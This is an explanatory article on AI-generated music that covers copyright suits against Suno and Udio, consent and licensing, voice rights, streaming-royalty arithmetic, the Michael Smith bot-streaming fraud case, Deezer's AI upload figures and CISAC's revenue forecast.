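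In August 2026 Billboard announced new tools for identifying and labelling AI songs, but continued to let them chart. Saving Country Music had argued that Billboard should exclude these songs, give them separate charts or at least mark them clearly. Luminate, which supplies Billboard's data, had already identified thousands of AI-generated items in its database, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework*.

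Labelling AI-generated songs suits a chart that records what people play, but excluding them makes more sense if the chart is a kind of prize. ARIA wants its charts to be both, describing them as a transparent measurement of the music Australia consumes while leaving some of that music out. IFPI has also applied its principles to the Official Saudi Arabia Chart, so if Malik used a generator to produce all the vocals and instruments for a song that became the most streamed in the kingdom, it would probably not appear there.

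## The case for AI music with consent and payment

IFPI's chart principles require any AI service used on a recording to be authorised and lawful. This condition reflects a broader view, held by record companies, collecting societies and many musicians, that AI music is acceptable if the people whose recordings or voices it uses have agreed and are paid. Someone who holds this view need not mind whether a song came from lived experience or how much of it a person made.

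"We're not anti-AI," says Ron Gubitz, director of the Music Artists Coalition, an American advocacy group, in NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026). He supports a framework that musicians' advocates set out in an open letter. Under it, creators would give informed consent and share in the value AI produces, and companies would be open about how they use and earn from the music.

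### The open letter of April 2024

The Artist Rights Alliance, an American non-profit, issued an earlier and better-known letter on 2 April 2024 with more than 200 signatures. AP lists Stevie Wonder, Billie Eilish, Nicki Minaj and Smokey Robinson among the signers. They called on AI developers, technology companies and digital music services to "cease the use of artificial intelligence" in ways that "infringe upon and devalue the rights of human artists".

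They also wanted the companies to pledge not to build or release any AI music tools or content that would "undermine or replace the human artistry" of musicians or keep them from being paid fairly, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Metro Boomin, Billie Eilish, more tell AI developers stop using artificial intelligence*.

The signers acknowledged that AI had creative possibilities and complained, among other things, that developers trained on existing work without permission. But the pledge requires more than permission and payment. A developer could license and pay for every recording it used and still break its promise not to replace human artistry by putting session singers out of work. This difference hardly mattered in 2024, when the signers and the record companies had a common opponent. It matters now because some of those companies have licensed generators that compete with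 musicians.

### What a generator takes from a recording

Developers keep the details of their systems private, but training a music generator generally goes like this:

1. The developer obtains an audio file. Suno has admitted taking training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free program that saves online video and sound as files, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026).
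2. Software converts the sound into a compact series of numbers and pairs it with a description, such as the genre, the mood and the lyrics.
3. The system predicts a missing stretch of the music. The training software compares the prediction with the real recording and slightly adjusts the system's internal settings, called parameters, so that the next prediction will be closer.
4. The developer repeats this across millions of recordings. The parameters come to reflect regularities, such as how a bass line usually follows the chords or how a soul singer slides up to a high note.
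5. When a user types a prompt, the system builds new audio from its parameters. It does not look anything up in the original files.

Rights holders say there is copying at several of these stages. The downloaded file is a copy, and so is the version the developer prepares for training. The parameters may also be a copy if they fit a song so closely that the system can reproduce it, which engineers call memorisation. Hits are especially prone to memorisation because they appear many times in the training data. A generated track that sounds like an existing song may also be a copy.

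Suno denies that its system stores songs. According to CMS's summary, it argued in Germany that the model only represents mathematical patterns derived from the training data. Suno can hardly deny copying songs in the early stages, since NPR quotes a 2024 court filing in which it said its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. The American lawsuits are therefore mostly about whether the law excuses that copying.

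### Fair use at its strongest

American law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market.

A developer can argue that copyright protects particular songs and recordings but not genres, chord progressions or ways of singing, which musicians have always learned from other people's records. On this argument, the developer copies recordings only to extract these unprotected patterns, and nobody listens to the copies. American courts have excused copying of this kind before. In 1992 a court allowed a games company to copy Sega's software to work out how to make compatible games, and in 2015 Google won a case over the millions of books it had scanned to build a search index.

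In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies that had trained chatbots on books, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. The judge in *Bartz* said the authors' complaint was no different from objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books.

Suno and Udio also have an argument that the chatbot companies lacked. American copyright in a sound recording covers only the recorded sounds themselves. Anyone with the right to use a song may hire a band to imitate a record of it as closely as possible. So a generated track that contains no sound from a label's recording doesn't infringe the copyright in that recording, however similar it is. The developers can argue that it would be strange for the law to permit such imitations but forbid the study of recordings needed to make them.

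The fair use defence is serious, but it is weakest on market harm. Google's index helped people find books without competing with them, whereas generated songs compete with human ones on the same streaming services. The labels call this market dilution. The judge in *Kadrey* thought this kind of argument would often succeed, and Meta won largely because the plaintiffs offered so little evidence for it.

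Training licences are also for sale now. A company that trains without one avoids a fee that its competitors pay, and the labels can count that fee as a loss. This argument risks being circular, because the owner of any work can say that it would have charged for the use, but that objection gets weaker with every licence that a generator company signs.

Another flaw in the comparison with a guitarist is that the guitarist normally gets the records lawfully. The labels allege that Suno got around YouTube's "rolling cipher", a technical measure meant to stop people from saving its streams. Section 1201 of the American copyright statute forbids breaking certain digital locks, and Suno could lose on that claim even if the training was fair use. It is disputed whether the cipher is one of those locks, because YouTube lets anyone play the same videos for free.

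### The lawsuits and what they have decided

The three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. The German collecting society GEMA has brought its own cases in Munich.

| Case | Claim | Decided by early December 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major labels v. Suno, June 2024 | Copied 560 recordings for training and broke YouTube's protection | Nothing on fair use; Warner has settled | Fair use, with the deciding motions due on 22 June 2027 |
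| Universal and Sony v. Suno, September 2026 | Copied 60,202 more recordings | Nothing on fair use | The whole claim; Suno has asked the court to pause it |
| Major labels v. Udio, June 2024 | Copied recordings for training | Nothing on fair use; Universal and Warner have settled | Sony's claim |
| Sony v. Udio, July 2026 | Copied 30,000 more tracks | Nothing on fair use | The whole claim |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Stored song lyrics in its model and reproduced them in ChatGPT | GEMA won in November 2025 | OpenAI's appeal |
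| GEMA v. Suno, January 2025 | Copied six compositions in training, in the model and in its outputs | GEMA largely won on 31 July 2026 | The damages; the judgment is not final |

No American court has yet decided whether training a music generator is fair use. In *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026), Tech Times expected a ruling last summer, but it did not come. According to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), the judge has since set a timetable that runs to mid-2027.

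Universal and Sony's second suit against Suno greatly increases the damages the company could face. The labels first tried to add the extra recordings to their existing case, but the judge said they belonged in a parallel one, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). American law normally lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work, with the top of the range reserved for wilful infringement. The maximum is $84 million for 560 recordings and about $9 billion for 60,202, which is more than the $5.4 billion at which investors valued Suno in June 2026. The minimum for 60,202 recordings is about $45 million, so the award would depend heavily on how blameworthy a jury found the company.

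Besides fair use, Suno has pleaded copyright misuse, the defence that an owner is using its copyright to control something the copyright doesn't cover. Judges seldom accept this defence, but the worry behind it is reasonable, because the three companies that own most famous recordings could use a licence requirement to decide which generators survive.

The suits against Udio have moved slowly too. Sony is the only major label still suing. Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) reports that a judge has ordered Udio to hand over a sample of its users' prompts and the resulting tracks by 18 December. If many users asked for imitations of Sony's artists, Sony would have better evidence that Udio takes customers from it. Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again* covers the additional 30,000 tracks.

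The other major labels settled before any judge ruled. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio in November and with Suno days later. Under all three settlements, the labels license music to the companies they had sued.

In September 2026 Suno released version 6 of its generator, which it says it built from scratch on licensed music from Warner, BMG, Believe and others. If so, that weakens any claim that such a generator can't be built with permission. Universal and Sony dispute Suno's account and allege that it trained indirectly on unlicensed music, according to Campbell (2026) in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. Even if version 6 is properly licensed, Suno would still be liable for anything it did wrong in building earlier versions. The owners of the rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music also sued Suno in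 November, as Chen (2026) reports in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*.

### What the Munich court found

In its case against OpenAI, GEMA showed that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs, and the court held that the model had memorised them.

For the case against Suno, GEMA tested the company's music generator with six hits, including "Forever Young", "Rasputin" and "Mambo No. 5". According to DW, GEMA gave it each song's lyrics, title and musical style, but no melody, rhythm or harmony. The results were very similar to the originals, and Suno admitted that it had trained on all six songs.

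The court found that Suno had infringed copyright in four ways: copying the songs for training in the United States, storing them in the model in Germany, offering that model to the public, and reproducing the songs in its outputs (The Freelance, *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). On storage, the judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards much of the detail in a recording but is still a copy of it. An English court had taken the opposite view of an image generator in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

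Surprisingly, the Munich court also ruled on Suno's training in the United States under American law. It could do so because German law gives collecting societies a special right to combine claims over foreign acts in one court. The judges decided all four fair use factors against Suno. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* explains that they distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because Suno's outputs were substantially similar to the songs it had copied.

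This distinction makes the ruling narrower than it looks. GEMA typed in the complete lyrics of very famous songs, such as "Mambo No. 5", which is close to asking for them by name. A general prompt like "sad country song about a truck" is unlikely to reproduce one of them. The test is good evidence that Suno's model had stored some hits, but it doesn't show how many other songs in the training data the model had stored. If a song left no recognisable trace, it can still be argued that the model learned only patterns from it.

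GEMA also sued over compositions, while the American labels are suing over recordings. The freedom to imitate a recording is not a defense for copying the tune. Suno could therefore lose in Munich and win in Massachusetts without the two rulings contradicting each other, and a German ruling doesn't bind American judges.

Suno must stop using the six songs without consent, disclose information about its profits and pay damages. It faces a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach. GEMA reads the judgment more broadly, saying in *Court rules in favour of music creators* that the use of its repertoire requires a licence and that AI companies must pay creators appropriately. According to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*, GEMA had asked for a share of Suno's subscription revenue, so it evidently wants generators to pay it rather than close down.

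### Spotify's remix and cover tool

Spotify is trying to build a tool that will let paying subscribers use AI to rework existing songs with permission, for example by turning a folk song into a dance track. It had not launched by early December 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Spotify is aiming for the first quarter of 2027 and considering a price of $4 to $5 a month on top of the normal subscription, though neither is final.

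Universal licensed the tool first, on 21 May 2026, for its recordings and the songs it publishes. Merlin, which negotiates digital licences for about 30,000 independent labels, followed on 4 August. The publisher Kobalt and the distribution company Believe have also signed. Spotify was still negotiating with Sony and Warner at the end of October.

Artists are included in Spotify's AI remix tool only if they opt in, even when their label has already licensed its catalogue. Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026) reports that artists who release their own music through Believe's service TuneCore have the same choice.

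Artists seem to be using their right to say no. Spotify's chief financial officer, Christian Luiga, said in November that the company believed its AI remix tool was ready but needed artists' agreement, and that launching with too few of them would make no sense. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Spotify-CFO deutet Problem bei KI-Remix-Tool an*, takes this as a hint that not enough have opted in. One person familiar with the plans told the Financial Times that current stars had been harder to recruit than some veterans. The delay is awkward for Spotify, but it is the best available sign that the consent is real, because the tool would probably be out by now if artists' agreement were a formality.

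Under the plan, royalties from a remix go to the artists behind the original song, not to the fan who made the remix. Luiga said that remix streams would be paid from the royalty pool like any others, and that subscriptions to the tool would bring in extra money. Spotify's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, has been pitching this to artists from the 1980s and 1990s, who would earn a larger share of the pool when other people played fans' remixes of their songs.

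But a larger share for them leaves less for others. A singer who refuses to take part can keep her songs out of the tool, but her royalties still come from the same pool as everyone else's, so she loses a little if listeners spend their time on remixes instead of her records. The subscription money may make up for this, depending on how Spotify divides it.

The tool may also let fans hear a song as if a different artist were covering it. Both the original artist and the one whose voice is used would have to agree. The reported plan pays the artists behind the original, but it is unclear what the artist whose voice is used would earn.

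### Who controls a singer's voice

Copyright protects a voice poorly because it covers a recording of someone singing, but not the qualities that make the singer recognisable. A new song sung by a voice clone may therefore copy neither a recording nor a composition, which is one reason Spotify has a separate rule against unauthorised clones.

American singers rely instead on the right of publicity, a mostly state-law right that lets people control the commercial use of their identity. In the leading case, Bette Midler turned down a Ford advertisement in the 1980s, so the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The agency had permission to use the song, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that deliberately imitating a distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product could be unlawful. Midler later won $400,000.

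That rule helps famous singers more than obscure ones because the imitated voice has to be widely known. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, goes further. It protects anyone's voice, including simulations of it, and can apply to companies whose tools mainly serve to make unauthorised copies. US senators proposed a national right over digital replicas in the NO FAKES Act in 2024 and again in 2025. In India, the Bombay High Court used existing law in July 2024 to grant the playback singer Arijit Singh interim protection against companies that offered AI versions of his voice.

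A lawsuit in Boston will test how far these rights apply to AI music generators. The songwriters Jason Isbell and David Lowery sued Suno in August 2026, and 16 more plaintiffs joined in November, including The Chicks and the estates of Willie Colón and Sam Moore. The plaintiffs rely on the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico and on an Illinois statute about biometric data such as voiceprints, according to *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026). They argue that a label's licence for a recording does not cover the artist's identity, so even a fully licensed generator could infringe their rights.

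Some examples in their complaint are stronger than others. They allege that version 6 responded to the name "Franz Nicolay" with accordion-led folk-punk, but nobody owns that style. The allegation about Colón, a salsa bandleader, is more troubling because the generator put his name into the lyrics. Suno says it turns artists' names into general descriptions of their music and does not permit direct imitation.

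Houghton's headline overstates the plaintiffs' progress. The judge refused to dismiss the case because the plaintiffs had just replaced the complaint Suno was challenging. The judge has not said whether their argument is right.

Consent is harder to establish when singers are dead, because nobody can ask them. Colón's heirs can object on his behalf, and Presley's can say what they think he would have wanted. Saudi listeners faced the same problem with the re-created voice of Talal Maddah.

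### When the label agrees and the musician was never asked

Labels usually own the recordings they release, so they can often legally license a recording without asking the people who made it. Suppose a violinist named Teresa played on a Warner session in 1998. Warner's licence may now allow Suno to train on her playing, but it would be odd to say that she agreed to this.

The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), a union that represents session players, sued Universal and Warner in June 2026, alleging that they licensed recordings to Suno and Udio without paying or crediting the musicians. Houghton (2026) explains in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* that the case depends on a clause in the union's agreement with the labels, which requires a label to notify the union and negotiate payment when it puts a recording to a "new use". The union says that training a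 generator is such a use.

The labels answer that the clause sets no rate for AI, so payment should be negotiated rather than decided in court. Warner's lawyers add that the generators "did not exist" when the parties signed their agreements, and that no contract entitles union members to any AI licensing revenue, according to Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit*. In September, the judge was still considering the labels' request to dismiss the case.

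Warner's point about timing supports both sides. If nobody foresaw generators in 1998, Teresa didn't bargain for a share of the proceeds, but she didn't agree to train one either. A clause about new uses would also be of little value if it covered only uses that people foresaw when it was written.

The union also accuses the labels of hypocrisy, because in 2024 they told the courts that generators harmed human creators. This is embarrassing for the labels but doesn't change what the agreement means. A more practical complaint is that the labels have refused to tell the union which recordings they licensed, since Teresa can't object to a use she doesn't know about. Some musicians, including SZA, have found their work in training data only through a search tool built by Alex Reisner, a journalist at The Atlantic.

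When Warner settled with Suno, it said artists and songwriters would have "full control over whether and how" their names, likenesses, voices and compositions appear in new AI-generated music. This promise is valuable, but it covers only the generator's output. It does not mention recordings, and Warner did not promise that artists could keep their recordings out of training.

So a label's consent counts as the artist's only if the artist had a real chance to refuse. Spotify's tool meets that standard for the singer whose name is on the record, but not clearly for the drummer. A licence to train on a whole catalogue doesn't clearly meet it either, unless the label asks each musician first. Asking would be slow and expensive, but the labels are well placed to do it because they hold the contracts and would receive the money.

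### Tracing a payment back to a song

When a fan remixes a song in Spotify's tool, Spotify knows which song was used and can pay for it. A prompt to Suno does not specify a song, and the result may be influenced by a million recordings. The model's parameters contain no record of which recording caused which adjustment during training.

In principle, a developer could measure a recording's influence on an output by retraining the generator without that recording and seeing how much less likely the output became. But training is expensive, and the developer would have to repeat it for every recording. Researchers have developed approximations that avoid this, but they are hard to check because the exact answer is too expensive to calculate.

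The method would also give strange results even if it worked perfectly. A generator trained on 50,000 reggae songs would sound much the same if any one of them were removed, so each song's measured influence would be close to zero. Paying each song for its individual effect would therefore leave the reggae musicians with almost nothing in total, even though the generator could not produce reggae at all without their songs.

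A method that takes less computation is to compare the output with the catalogue and pay the owners of the songs it most resembles. This works for near copies like those GEMA obtained. For most outputs, however, it measures similarity, not influence, so it might pay the owner of a song the generator was never trained on.

The remaining choice is to share the money by formula, for example equally among all recordings or by number of streams. Suno has more than two million paying subscribers. If each paid $10 a month and Suno passed on 30 per cent (both figures invented for illustration), rights holders would receive $6 million a month. Split equally among ten million recordings, that would be 60 cents each. If the money were split by streams, stars would get a worthwhile sum and most musicians a fraction of a cent.

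An approximate payment can be fair. Collecting societies have long charged bars and shops a flat fee for playing music and divided it using samples and estimates, because nobody writes down every song. Musicians mostly accept this as better than getting nothing. They could accept the same from a generator, provided they know the formula and can see that the money reached them. According to Houghton, some labels also took shares in the AI companies as part of their settlements. A rise in the value of those shares isn't tied to any particular song, so unless the labels publish how they divide the gains, Teresa can't tell whether any of the money was hers.

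## Whether AI tracks take money from musicians

A licence can pay musicians for the use of their music to train a generator, but it does not protect the income they already have. AI tracks could reduce that income if people use bots to play them and collect royalties, if real listeners choose them over other music, or if an advertiser generates a tune instead of hiring a composer. Streaming services pay for plays, so the number of tracks uploaded, which news reports quote most often, has little direct effect on what musicians earn.

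### Spotify's royalty formula

Spotify does not pay a fixed price for each play. It puts roughly two-thirds of its income from subscriptions and advertising into a royalty pool, which it divides among rights holders in proportion to streams:

payment = royalty pool × (the rights holder's eligible streams ÷ all eligible streams)

This is an approximation. Spotify calculates payments separately for each country, and it pays songwriters and the owners of recordings from separate parts of the money. A label often owns the recording, in which case the musician's share depends on their contract with the label.

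A stream is eligible only if someone plays the track for at least 30 seconds. Since early 2024, a recording must also have had at least 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months to earn anything. Those streams must come from a minimum number of listeners, which Spotify keeps secret to make cheating harder. If a recording falls short, the money it would have earned goes to recordings that qualify.

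Suppose the pool for one month is $990,000 and listeners play 99 million eligible streams, so each stream is worth one cent. These numbers are invented, and a real stream is worth less. Ines, a singer who owns her recordings, has 100,000 streams and gets $1,000.

If someone then uploads a million AI tracks, or even a hundred million, and nobody plays them, Ines still gets $1,000. The pool is still $990,000 and the total is still 99 million streams.

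The next month he has bots play his tracks a million times, concentrating on a thousand of them so that each one reaches the minimum. If Spotify doesn't notice, the total rises to 100 million streams, 1 per cent of them from bots. A stream is now worth 0.99 cents, so Ines gets $990, and every other honest payment also falls by 1 per cent. The uploader collects $9,900, which is the amount everyone else has lost. If Spotify does notice and discards the fake plays, Ines gets $1,000 again.

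WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, also says that services pay from a finite pool, so a fraudulent payment leaves less for everyone else. The law firm Venable (2026) argues that the main risk from AI is the way abundance changes incentives, rather than abundance itself. Unplayed tracks take nothing from the pool, but a large supply of cheap tracks makes fake plays easier to hide.

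The rules against abuse also take small sums from legitimate musicians. A songwriter whose recording gets 900 plays a year earns nothing from it, just as a spammer would. At a third of a cent per play, she loses about $3. The sum is trivial, but she may still resent that it goes to more popular musicians.

### The North Carolina fraud case

Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, used bots to collect royalties. Court filings date his scheme from 2017 to 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*.

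According to the Justice Department's September 2024 indictment, Smith calculated in October 2017 that his 1,040 bot accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 daily plays. He expected to earn half a cent per play, or about $1.2 million a year.

Smith needed a lot of songs, whatever their quality, because a billion plays of one song would attract attention. The same plays could pass for ordinary listening if they were spread over tens of thousands of songs. From about 2018, according to the indictment, the chief executive of an AI music company supplied him with thousands of songs a week. Smith released them under invented artist names such as "Calm Baseball". He eventually had hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, and his bots played them billions of times.

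In an email of February 2024, Michael Smith boasted of more than 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019. Prosecutors alleged that he had taken more than $10 million. Damian Williams, the US attorney at the time, said the royalties should have gone to musicians, songwriters and other rights holders. GZERO Media's *The $10 million Spotify scam* instead describes the money as stolen from streaming services, including Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music. The royalty formula supports Williams's account, because a service that divides a fixed pool pays out the same total with or without the fraud, and the fraud reduces the share that goes to other rights holders.

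On 19 March 2026 Smith pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* says the case has been described as the first American criminal prosecution for AI-assisted streaming fraud. The charge carries a maximum of five years in prison, compared with 20 for each of the original charges. Smith agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 and, according to The Music Network, could also face a fine of up to $250,000 and three years' supervised release. At the time of the plea, the judge had scheduled sentencing for 29 July 2026.

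The GZERO headline is unfair to Spotify in one respect. After the indictment, Spotify said that Smith had earned only about $60,000 of the $10 million from its service. If so, he made nearly all his money elsewhere, and the case is better evidence that detection varies between services than that Spotify is easy to defraud.

Smith's $10 million over seven years comes to about $1.4 million a year. The world's record companies earned $31.7 billion in 2025, nearly 70 per cent of it from streaming, according to AFP's *Key highlights from IFPI Global Music Report 2026* (2026). His yearly takings were less than a hundredth of one per cent of that streaming income, so no individual musician would have noticed the loss. The worry is that there may be many others like him, some not yet caught.

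### How much AI music Deezer receives

Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on AI music, and has counted fully AI-generated tracks since it introduced its detection software in January 2025. ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms* gives their share for early 2025, and Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* extends the figures to November. Deezer's own announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), covers October 2026.

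| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of all new tracks |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 | About 90,000 | More than 50% on the busiest days |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | More than 50% on the busiest days |

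The last two rows are easy to misread. PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, a Hungarian report from July, states under its headline that more than half of daily uploads are AI-generated, but according to its text this was true only on the busiest days. The average was presumably somewhat under half. Growth seems to have slowed after June, unless Deezer repeated its summer figure in October.

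AI tracks account for a much smaller share of streams than of uploads. In November 2025 Deezer put them at about 0.5 per cent of streams and said that up to 70 per cent of those streams were fraudulent. The figures had risen by January 2026, when Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reported 1 to 3 per cent of streams, with up to 85 per cent of them fraudulent in 2025. Deezer gave the same range for streams in April and October. In October it was still using the 2025 fraud figure, so it is unclear whether fraud has become more or less common since then.

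If AI tracks make up 2 per cent of streams, the middle of Deezer's range, and 85 per cent of those streams are fraudulent, then fake plays of AI tracks account for 1.7 per cent of all streams on Deezer and real plays of AI tracks for 0.3 per cent. Deezer excludes the fake plays it detects from its royalty calculations, so those plays take no money from musicians. It does pay royalties on the real plays, which under the simple formula would leave about 0.3 per cent less for everyone else.

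That estimate is probably a little low. Deezer usually says "up to" 85 per cent, and if the true rate is lower, people are playing more AI music than this. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* gives "around 85%" instead. Even if every play were real, AI tracks would take no more than about 3 per cent. These figures exclude fraud that Deezer fails to detect, which nobody can count, and plays of AI tracks that its software mistakes for human recordings.

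Most of the fraud on Deezer doesn't seem to involve AI music. The company found that 8 per cent of all streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fake plays of AI tracks made up at most 2.6 per cent of all streams, based on the top of Deezer's range. So about two-thirds of the fake plays, and possibly nearly nine-tenths, were of music that Deezer did not classify as fully AI-generated. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from slightly different periods. Still, a service that banned AI music would probably continue to have most of its fraud.

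Deezer also says it is "evident" that people upload AI tracks primarily to commit fraud, but its figures don't establish that because they cover streams, not uploaders. One operation with a thousand bots can produce more streams than ten thousand hobbyists whose songs nobody hears. Nearly all of Tidal's AI-tagged tracks had gone unplayed, and a fraudster earns nothing from an unplayed track. Some of those tracks may belong to fraudsters who haven't used them yet, but others must come from people who hoped for an audience.

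In July 2026 Deezer said it would start removing AI tracks that someone had tried to profit from through fake plays, as well as AI tracks that nobody had played for six months. Removing the tracks with fake plays protects the royalty pool, but removing the unplayed ones only tidies the catalogue, because they weren't earning royalties.

### Whether Spotify and Deezer agree

Spotify says that tracks made mainly from prompts get a "de minimis" amount of listening. This is compatible with Deezer's figures, because Deezer emphasises how much AI music arrives rather than how much of it people play.

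Spotify has far more listeners than Deezer, so it can better judge how much AI music people play. But it has published no percentage, and "de minimis" could mean 0.1 per cent or 2 per cent. Spotify also has reasons to understate the figure. If AI tracks were taking a noticeable part of the royalty pool, labels would press Spotify to exclude those tracks or pay less for them, and it would be harder to defend a policy of leaving the choice of tools to artists.

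Deezer gives numbers, but only for its own smaller service. It also licenses its detection software to other companies, so an alarming announcement about AI uploads can also promote that software. Its upload and fraud figures, which only Deezer can check, therefore call for some caution. Its estimate of streams is more credible, because a seller of AI detection would have little reason to understate how much people listen to AI music.

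Neither company is measuring how much AI music people would play if it competed on equal terms. Deezer removed more than 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026, and Spotify has done the same with 50 million tracks it considers slop or spam. Those decisions partly explain why AI tracks have small audiences. If the services reversed them, real listening could grow, and so could the amount of money AI tracks take from other musicians.

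### When real people play AI tracks

Some evidence suggests that AI music already reaches many ordinary listeners, if only in small amounts. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57 per cent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. They were moving from other streaming services, so the figure gives some indication of listening on those services, which don't publish this data. A summary at the top of Deezer's announcement shortens this to "57% of people", which is too broad because people who switch services may not be typical. The figure also includes people with only one AI track among two thousand songs.

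Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) found no sustained rise in listening to match the rise in uploads. But if real people did play the AI tracks in Ines's example a million times, the effect on her would depend on what they would have done otherwise.

If they play the AI tracks in addition to their usual music, the total rises to 100 million and Ines loses $10, just as she did with the bots. She loses money even though nobody has stopped listening to her, because subscribers pay the same monthly fee however much they play, so the extra listening adds streams without adding money.

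If listeners play the AI tracks instead of other music, the total stays at 99 million streams and each is still worth one cent. Ines then loses nothing unless people stopped playing her songs. The musicians whose songs were replaced lose $10,000 between them. They probably record gentle piano pieces or beats to study by, since listeners who only want background music have little reason to prefer one recording to another.

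The royalty pool would grow if AI music attracted more subscribers, and musicians could in principle earn more overall. No published figures suggest that this has happened.

Losing money because listeners choose AI songs is also different from losing it to a fraudster. When someone chooses a song by Breaking Rust over one by a human country singer, the singer loses a stream, as she would to a new human rival. Musicians who object therefore need a further reason. The most obvious is that the developer trained the generator on their recordings without permission, in which case they are losing income to a competitor that used their own work. That complaint is much weaker if the developer has licensed the training data and paid them for it.

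### Background music and advertising

A composer who writes a 20-second tune for a furniture advertisement might earn a fee from the agency and then royalties whenever television channels broadcast it. If the agency uses a music generator instead, the composer loses both. This loss involves no Spotify streams and doesn't shift any share of a royalty pool to someone else.

This kind of work seems more vulnerable than streaming. The buyer is a business trying to save money, and the audience usually hasn't come for the music. A shop owner who wants eight hours of inoffensive jazz doesn't need a well-known singer. Streaming services can partly protect musicians by keeping AI tracks out of recommendations, but nobody does the same when an agency chooses music to go under a voice-over.

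There is little evidence of how much work composers have already lost. The consultancy PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in Music, and Audiovisual* (2024) found that businesses were already using AI to a limited extent for background music in advertisements and public places. It projected that by 2028 AI would account for about 60 per cent of the revenue of music libraries, which sell ready-made tracks for films, advertisements and shops. This is plausible, since these customers care little about who made the music.

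### CISAC's forecast for 2028

The widely quoted claim that AI puts 24 per cent of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028, or about €4 billion a year, comes from a study by PMP Strategy for CISAC, the international confederation of authors' and composers' societies. "Creators" here means songwriters and composers, and "revenue" means the money that collecting societies gather for them.

The consultants started with CISAC's figures for 2023 and divided them into segments, such as digital services, television and radio, and live and background music. They projected what each segment would earn in 2028 if generative AI did not exist, mostly by extending past growth. They then estimated a "cannibalisation rate" for each segment, meaning the share of income that creators would lose to fully AI-generated music. The rate was 30 per cent for digital services, about 22 per cent for television and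 radio, and about the same for live and background music. Applying these rates to the projections and adding up the losses gives roughly €4 billion for 2028.

The estimate depends almost entirely on those rates, which PMP Strategy based on interviews and workshops with collecting societies and industry experts in 2024, not on measurement. These people know the business well, but many of them want governments to make AI companies pay. If the rates turn out to be half as high, the loss is €2 billion. CISAC's press release, *Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI* (2024), nevertheless called the work a study "measuring" the economic impact of AI, although most of that impact was still four years away.

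The 24 per cent is also a reduction from projected income in 2028, not from today's income. PMP Strategy projected that creators would earn about €16 billion that year without AI, and therefore about €12 billion with it, compared with about €10 billion in 2023. If the forecast is right, creators as a group will still earn around a fifth more in 2028 than they did in 2023, before inflation. Missing out on the extra growth would be a real loss, but many readers of "24 per cent at risk" will think creators' current income is going to fall by a quarter.

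Only about €0.9 billion of the €4 billion comes from music streaming. Most of the rest comes from sources that get much less attention in the debate over AI music, such as social media videos, television and shops.

PMP Strategy's forecast for streaming looks too high so far. One of its charts appears to put AI music at about 5 per cent of streaming revenue in 2025, rising to around 20 per cent in 2028. Deezer reported in November 2025 that AI music made up 0.5 per cent of its streams, and has since reported 1 to 3 per cent, most of which it judged fraudulent and did not pay for. Deezer is only one service, though, and a share of streams is not quite the same as a share of revenue.

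One reason may be that PMP Strategy thought streaming services might generate tracks themselves and put them in mood playlists to save on royalties. Several services have instead kept AI tracks out of recommendations, refused to pay for them or deleted them. The consultants said their estimate applied "under current conditions", which have since changed. Nothing similar has happened in advertising or background music, so the larger part of the forecast could still prove accurate even if the streaming part does not.

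The €4 billion forecast is too narrow in other respects. It leaves out losses to record companies and publishers, as Music Business Worldwide pointed out when the study appeared. It also excludes composers' upfront fees, because collecting societies don't handle those. To use invented figures, if the composer of the furniture tune lost a €3,000 fee and €400 in royalties, the forecast would count only the €400. The forecast omits losses to the session musicians and singers who would have performed the music, too.

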